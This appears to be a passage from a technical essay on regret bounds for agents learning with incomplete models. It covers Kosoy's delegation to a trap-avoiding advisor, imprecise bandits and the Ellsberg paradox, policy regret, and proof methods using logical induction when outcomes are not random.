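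*Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, an earlier essay on the idea, suggests that an agent could quickly learn a simple incomplete model and use it for long-term planning, however complex the environment. The theorem supports planning over any fixed number of steps but doesn't show that the agent would learn quickly. Kosoy also doesn't analyze computational complexity, so the theorem doesn't provide a forecaster that an embedded agent could run.

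## Regret bounds for reinforcement learning without a complete model

An agent that uses Kosoy's forecasts still has to choose actions, and the forecasting theorem does not limit how much reward the agent loses while it learns. Regret bounds in reinforcement learning limit this loss, but most assume that the agent's list of hypotheses includes a complete model of its environment and that no mistake is permanent. Kosoy has since proved bounds that relax one or the other assumption, but they concern random outcomes, and only some of the proof methods also work for mathematical claims.

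### States, actions and regret

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. In each round, the agent sees the current state and takes an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a reward between 0 and 1. A bandit problem is simpler because the agent's actions have no effect on later rounds.

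To compare endless streams of rewards, researchers often discount later ones by a factor γ slightly below 1. If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards, the total is

(1 − γ) × (R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …),

which lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry about 63% of the weight. With γ = 0.999, it takes 1,000 rounds to reach that share. The number 1/(1 − γ) is called the planning horizon.

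Regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for the environment minus that of the agent's policy. An agent learns its environment if its regret goes to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. This is harder to achieve than low regret relative to experts, which compares forecasts on one fixed sequence of outcomes, because the best policy here may lead to states that the agent never reaches.

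### What the usual bounds assume

The usual bounds assume realizability, which is hard to satisfy when agents learn about each other. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy with low regret against everything in H may not itself belong to H. If Bob uses a low-regret strategy outside H, Alice's assumption about him is false. The problem of finding a natural class that contains its own learners is known as the grain of truth problem. It remains open in general, despite some progress with reflective oracles.

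One could instead assume nothing about the environment and compare the agent with the best policy in a given class. But Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning, such guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data.

The bounds also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which it can't. The agent starts in a state with reward 1. Action a keeps it there, while action b takes it to a state with reward 0 that it can never leave. In a second environment, a and b are swapped. Suppose the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and its first action is a with probability q. That action traps it with probability 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so in one environment its regret is at least γ/2, and no later learning can reduce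 this.

According to Kosoy, most known bounds avoid this problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the state after each one or compare the agent with the best policy starting from the state its earlier behaviour led to. Under this comparison, an agent in a trap incurs no further regret, since no policy could do better from there. Algorithms with such guarantees for general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, which may be acceptable in a simulation but is not in surgery.

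A Markov decision process also gives every action definite consequences, whether or not the agent takes it, and those consequences depend only on the state and the action. Neither assumption is safe for a program that other programs can read. Oesterheld and colleagues leave the rewards of untaken options undefined, and in their Simplified Adversarial Offer, the payoff of the risky option depends on the agent's own program.

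### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy deals with traps by adding an advisor, such as a human expert. In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor and observes the advisor's action. In every state, the advisor must avoid all actions that reduce the reward obtainable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with probability above some fixed ε. An advisor who picks at random among the safe actions can meet both conditions. An agent that always delegated would therefore avoid traps, but it might never earn much reward.

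The agent starts with N hypotheses of equal probability, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It works in intervals of T rounds.

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, the agent checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent delegates.
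3. After each round, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η.

The check works because the advisor never takes a harmful action. If the true hypothesis is still on the list and assigns a nonzero probability to the advisor taking an action, that action is safe.

In the example with two environments, the advisor takes action a under one hypothesis and action b under the other. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the advisor would never take the planned action under the other one, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice then reveals the true environment, and the agent needs no more help.

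For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that the regret is at most a constant times

[N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions and t measures the cost of mistakes that the agent can recover from. To halve the bound, the planning horizon must be 16 times longer. The number of delegations grows only like the fourth root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer requires about ten times as many.

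The proof measures how much the agent learns each time it delegates. The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's action provides, on average, at least order ηε nats of information. An agent with N equally likely hypotheses lacks only ln N nats, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order (ln N)/(ηε). With ten hypotheses, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, this is 230, up to a constant factor. A higher threshold η reduces the number of delegations but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis.

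This result no longer assumes that the environment has no traps, but it still assumes realizability, now for both the advisor and the environment. No human expert is perfectly safe in every state, and the theorem doesn't cover an advisor who makes rare fatal errors. The regret bound also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. Increasing the number from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the bound by more than 1,000, whereas in Bayesian forecasting the same increase adds only ln 100, about 4.6, to the bound on regret in log loss.

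### Worst-case reward with two actions

An incomplete model may not determine an action's expected reward, so the agent needs a rule for choosing without it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses a standard rule from the theory of imprecise probability. The agent finds each action's lowest expected reward over all distributions in the convex set and takes the action for which it is highest.

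Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The agent can buy a $40 ticket that pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball is red. Its model allows any probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7.

| Action | Expected gain if red has probability 0.3 | Expected gain if red has probability 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | −$10 | $30 | −$10 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

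The agent declines. It would pay at most $30 for this ticket, and also at most $30 for a ticket on black. With a single probability p for red, the tickets would be worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which add up to $100. In experiments, people usually value either ticket less than the same ticket for an urn they know is half red. No single probability can explain this pattern, called the Ellsberg paradox.

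Randomising can raise an agent's worst-case expected value. Suppose the agent can name a colour for free and wins $100 if the ball matches. Naming either colour has a worst-case expected value of $30, but if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, its expected win is $50 whatever the urn contains.

### Learning which incomplete model is true

Kosoy studies a bandit problem in which the agent has to learn the convex sets. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. In each round, the agent takes an action, an opponent picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that action, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The opponent represents whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Regret after T rounds is

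T × V* − (expected total reward),

where V* is the highest worst-case reward that any action has under the true hypothesis.

In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Residents make an unknown but constant expected number of trips to the beach or the cinema, and they divide these trips unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. The reward for a given setting therefore lacks the fixed distribution that ordinary bandit methods require. The reward may also jump when the duration of a light crosses some threshold, which rules out the usual methods for infinitely many actions. The only assumption in the incomplete model is that the expected total number of trips is constant.

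For hypotheses that impose linear equations like this one on the expected outcome, Kosoy proves that regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound increases with the square of the number of parameters but doesn't depend on the number of actions. It also depends on how sharply the set of solutions to the equations crosses the set of possible outcomes. If it only grazes the edge, a small error in the equations can change the worst case a lot.

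The algorithm uses optimism. It keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest worst-case reward, and repeats the best action for that hypothesis. If the average outcome satisfies the chosen hypothesis's equations, the agent earns at least the reward it guarantees, which is at least V* even if the hypothesis is false. If the average outcome violates the equations, the agent can rule out a substantial part of the set, which can't happen many times.

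The theorem requires hypotheses to be stated as equations, which excludes some useful incomplete models, such as the looser rule that each even-numbered bit copies the one before it with a probability of at least 99%. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses stated as inequalities often lead to poor bounds.

V* is also a weaker benchmark than the usual one. Suppose the agent in the urn example is offered the $40 ticket every day, and red always has probability 0.7. If the true hypothesis allows probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, V* is zero. The agent can decline every ticket without regret, although buying them would have earned $30 a day on average. If the list also contains the hypothesis that red has a probability of exactly 0.7, both hypotheses are true. An agent with low regret relative to every true hypothesis must then learn to buy the tickets.

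### An efficient learner, and problems too hard for one

Kosoy does not bound the computation the algorithm needs. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for the special case where the actions form a ball in one space, the outcomes form a ball in another, the reward is linear in both, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the expected outcome.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and expected outcome it considers possible. In a simple version, it plays one action for n rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid in that direction. Each enlargement more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid. Because the outcomes are bounded, the determinant is also bounded, so the number of enlargements is at most of order log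 n.

A block of n rounds that leads to an enlargement may cost as much as n. Any other block costs about √n, because an average of n noisy outcomes is accurate to about 1/√n. The total regret is of order

n log n + T/√n,

and setting n = T^(2/3) makes it about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, this means blocks of 10,000 rounds and a regret of roughly 10,000.

A better version does not wait for a block to finish. It picks the action x with the highest value of

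min over y of [reward(x, y) + λ × p(x, y)],

where p(x, y) is larger the further the combination of action x and outcome y lies from what the learner has seen. The learner ends a block of n rounds as soon as n × p reaches 1 for the average outcome. Each block then costs about λ, plus about 1/λ for every round. There are about log T blocks, so the total is about λ log T + T/λ. With λ = √T, the regret over a million rounds is roughly 1,000 on the same scale. Kosoy and Pathak credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement, working from their notes. No learner can beat the order √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

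Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time learner exists unless P = NP. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This matters for incomplete models because the probability distributions over a finite set of observations form a simplex. Kosoy's √T bound covers that case, but its algorithm may take too long to run. With a simplex, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

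With finitely many actions, an ordinary bandit algorithm has low regret relative to V*, because it has low regret relative to the best fixed action in hindsight, and that action earns at least V* on average.

None of these results covers states that persist between rounds. Kosoy and Pathak report that Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the approach to a wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning with finite sets of states and actions. That paper proves regret bounds but does not address efficient computation.

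### When the environment reacts to the agent

The worst-case standard protects an agent from an opponent who reacts badly to its choices, but it leaves out the benefits of getting the opponent to behave better. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, and 1 for defecting alone. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always defects gets 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round. Given the opponent's actual moves, cooperating would never have earned more, so the agent has no regret in the ordinary sense. But an agent that always cooperated would have earned 0.6 a round, or about 399 more over 1,000 rounds.

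In 2012, Arora, Dekel and Tewari introduced policy regret to measure this loss. It compares the agent's reward with what the agent would have earned by taking one fixed action from the beginning, with the environment responding to that action. No agent can keep policy regret low in every environment, because a single early action may determine all later rewards, as in a trap.

An agent can keep its policy regret low if each reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The agent repeats each action for a block of B rounds and ignores the first m rewards in the block. The remaining rewards are those it would have received in those rounds by always taking that action. Over T rounds, a bandit algorithm that treats each block as one round then has a regret of order √(TB), and the ignored rounds add at most mT/B. With m = 1, a million rounds and blocks of 100, each term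 is about 10,000. A block length of order T^(1/3) gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

This method also helps with the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent gets up to $100 extra if a predictor expects it to take the $5 bill instead of the $10 bill. Suppose the predictor bases its forecast on how often the agent took the five in the last 100 rounds. An agent that tries each choice for a single round still earns more from the ten, but one that repeats each choice for several thousand rounds finds that the five leads to $105 a round and the ten to $10. This calculation no longer applies if the predictor reads the agent's program, because its forecasts may then depend on more than recent actions.

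### Proof methods when nothing is random

Unlike the outcomes in these bandit and reinforcement learning problems, mathematical claims have no probability distribution. None of the proofs by Kosoy or by Kosoy and Pathak uses a logical inductor. Oesterheld and colleagues treat logical uncertainty, but their guarantees hold only in the limit. They argue that there can be no theory of how best to use, for instance, ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem. A regret bound is a less ambitious goal, since the agent only has to do nearly as well as the policies on a list.

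The proofs that transfer most easily track a bounded quantity, such as the weight of the remaining experts, a trader's wealth, or the determinant in Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm. Tracking this quantity requires no probabilities.

With prompt answers, LIA's limit on wealth even gives a regret bound for decisions. Suppose that in each round, the loss of every action is a known function of whether some claim is true, and the agent takes the action with the lowest expected loss at the market price. By the identity that Perdomo and Recht use for defensive forecasting, the agent's regret relative to a fixed action is at most a weighted sum of price errors. If the truth of the claim changes an action's loss by at most B, and an efficient program can compute the weights as a continuous function of the prices, then

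regret ≤ 4B√(T ln C),

where C is the limit on the wealth of a trader who bets on these errors. For the hundredth trader on the list and B = 1, this is about 34,000 over a million rounds, or 0.034 a round. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from their lemmas and the earlier calculation with reinvested winnings.

Like the earlier bounds, this one fails if answers come late. It also fails if the claims are about the rewards of particular actions, as in the five-and-ten problem.

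Besides a bounded quantity, Kosoy's proof for delegation requires that the agent can compute how likely each hypothesis makes every observation, and whether the hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking a planned action. If a hypothesis involves a long computation, the agent may not be able to compute either in time. It could delegate whenever it is unsure, but the advisor's action might then provide no information that the agent can use, so the limit on the number of delegations would no longer hold.

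Concentration inequalities bound the probability that an average is far from its expected value. Kosoy and Pathak use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which allows the expected value to change from round to round and so works even if an opponent picks the distributions. For example, the average of 10,000 outcomes between 0 and 1 has less than a 0.1% chance of differing from the average of their expected values by more than 0.02.

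A digit of π is not random, so the inequality doesn't apply. If answers arrive promptly, an argument using a trader can replace the inequality. LIA's prices then have a total error of at most 2√(T ln C) on any efficient test. This bound grows at the same rate as the random error in the inequality but doesn't depend on chance. The argument fails when answers arrive late, as the earlier example with blocks of claims about a single digit showed.

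### Planning with market prices

Optimism works in Kosoy's bandit because a few unknown numbers govern all the actions, so a payoff that is lower than expected also helps the agent choose better later. Mathematical claims may not share any unknowns in this way. Suppose that every day an agent can take 60 cents or a bet that pays $1 if a new, very distant binary digit of π is a 1. Until someone computes the digit, it is a 1 in some plausible world, so an agent that values each option by its best plausible payoff bets on the digit every day. If about half the digits are 1s, the agent averages about 50 cents a day instead of 60, and it never improves, because learning one digit doesn't rule out either value for the next.

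For planning over many steps, proofs often use the simulation lemma. Suppose two Markov decision processes have the same rewards, and for every state and action, the probabilities they assign to any set of next states differ by at most δ. The value of any policy then differs between them by at most

γδ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the difference is at most 0.099. Small errors matter because the two processes can diverge at each step. The same proof works for convex sets if the opponent can choose a new distribution at every step and δ measures the distance between the sets.

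The lemma requires accurate predictions for every action in every state, including actions that the agent never takes, such as taking the ten in the five-and-ten problem. A logical inductor doesn't meet this condition. Similarly, an agent that used market prices to predict another program, as in Levine's example, would need to know how that program would respond to moves that the agent never makes. Even for actions that the agent does take, the logical induction criterion gives no bound on when the error will fall below a given δ.

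The decision-estimation coefficient avoids part of this problem because it requires accuracy only for the actions the agent takes. Let Q be the agent's current estimate of the environment, let p be a probability distribution over actions, and let c be a positive number. The coefficient is

min over p of max over M of [regret of p under M − c × (squared error of Q under M)],

where M ranges over the possible models and the error is averaged over actions drawn from p. A high value means that the agent could lose a lot in a round without discovering that its estimate is wrong. If the agent draws its action from the best p, then after T rounds

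regret ≤ T × (highest coefficient) + c × (total squared error).

For a bandit with K actions, the coefficient is at most of order K/c. If the total squared error is at most E, choosing the best c gives regret of order √(KTE). One could adapt the definition to convex sets by using worst-case rewards and measuring the distance from Q to a set instead of to a single distribution.

LIA has a similar limit on errors when answers arrive promptly, since its regret in squared loss relative to the hundredth forecaster is at most about 142. But this limit is relative to another forecaster, while the coefficient requires estimates close to the truth. If no efficient forecaster can predict a digit of π, even a sensible price of 50 cents has a squared error of 0.25 each time, so E is T/4 and the regret bound grows in proportion to T.

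One could count only the errors that an efficient forecaster would have avoided. M would then range over efficient forecasters instead of true models, and someone would have to prove that the inequality still limits the agent's actual losses. The random choice of actions is also a problem, because Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about adding observed data to the database requires an efficient program that lists the data, and no program can list truly random draws. Pseudorandom draws would satisfy this requirement, but the regret bound would then also require that neither the environment nor the traders could predict them.
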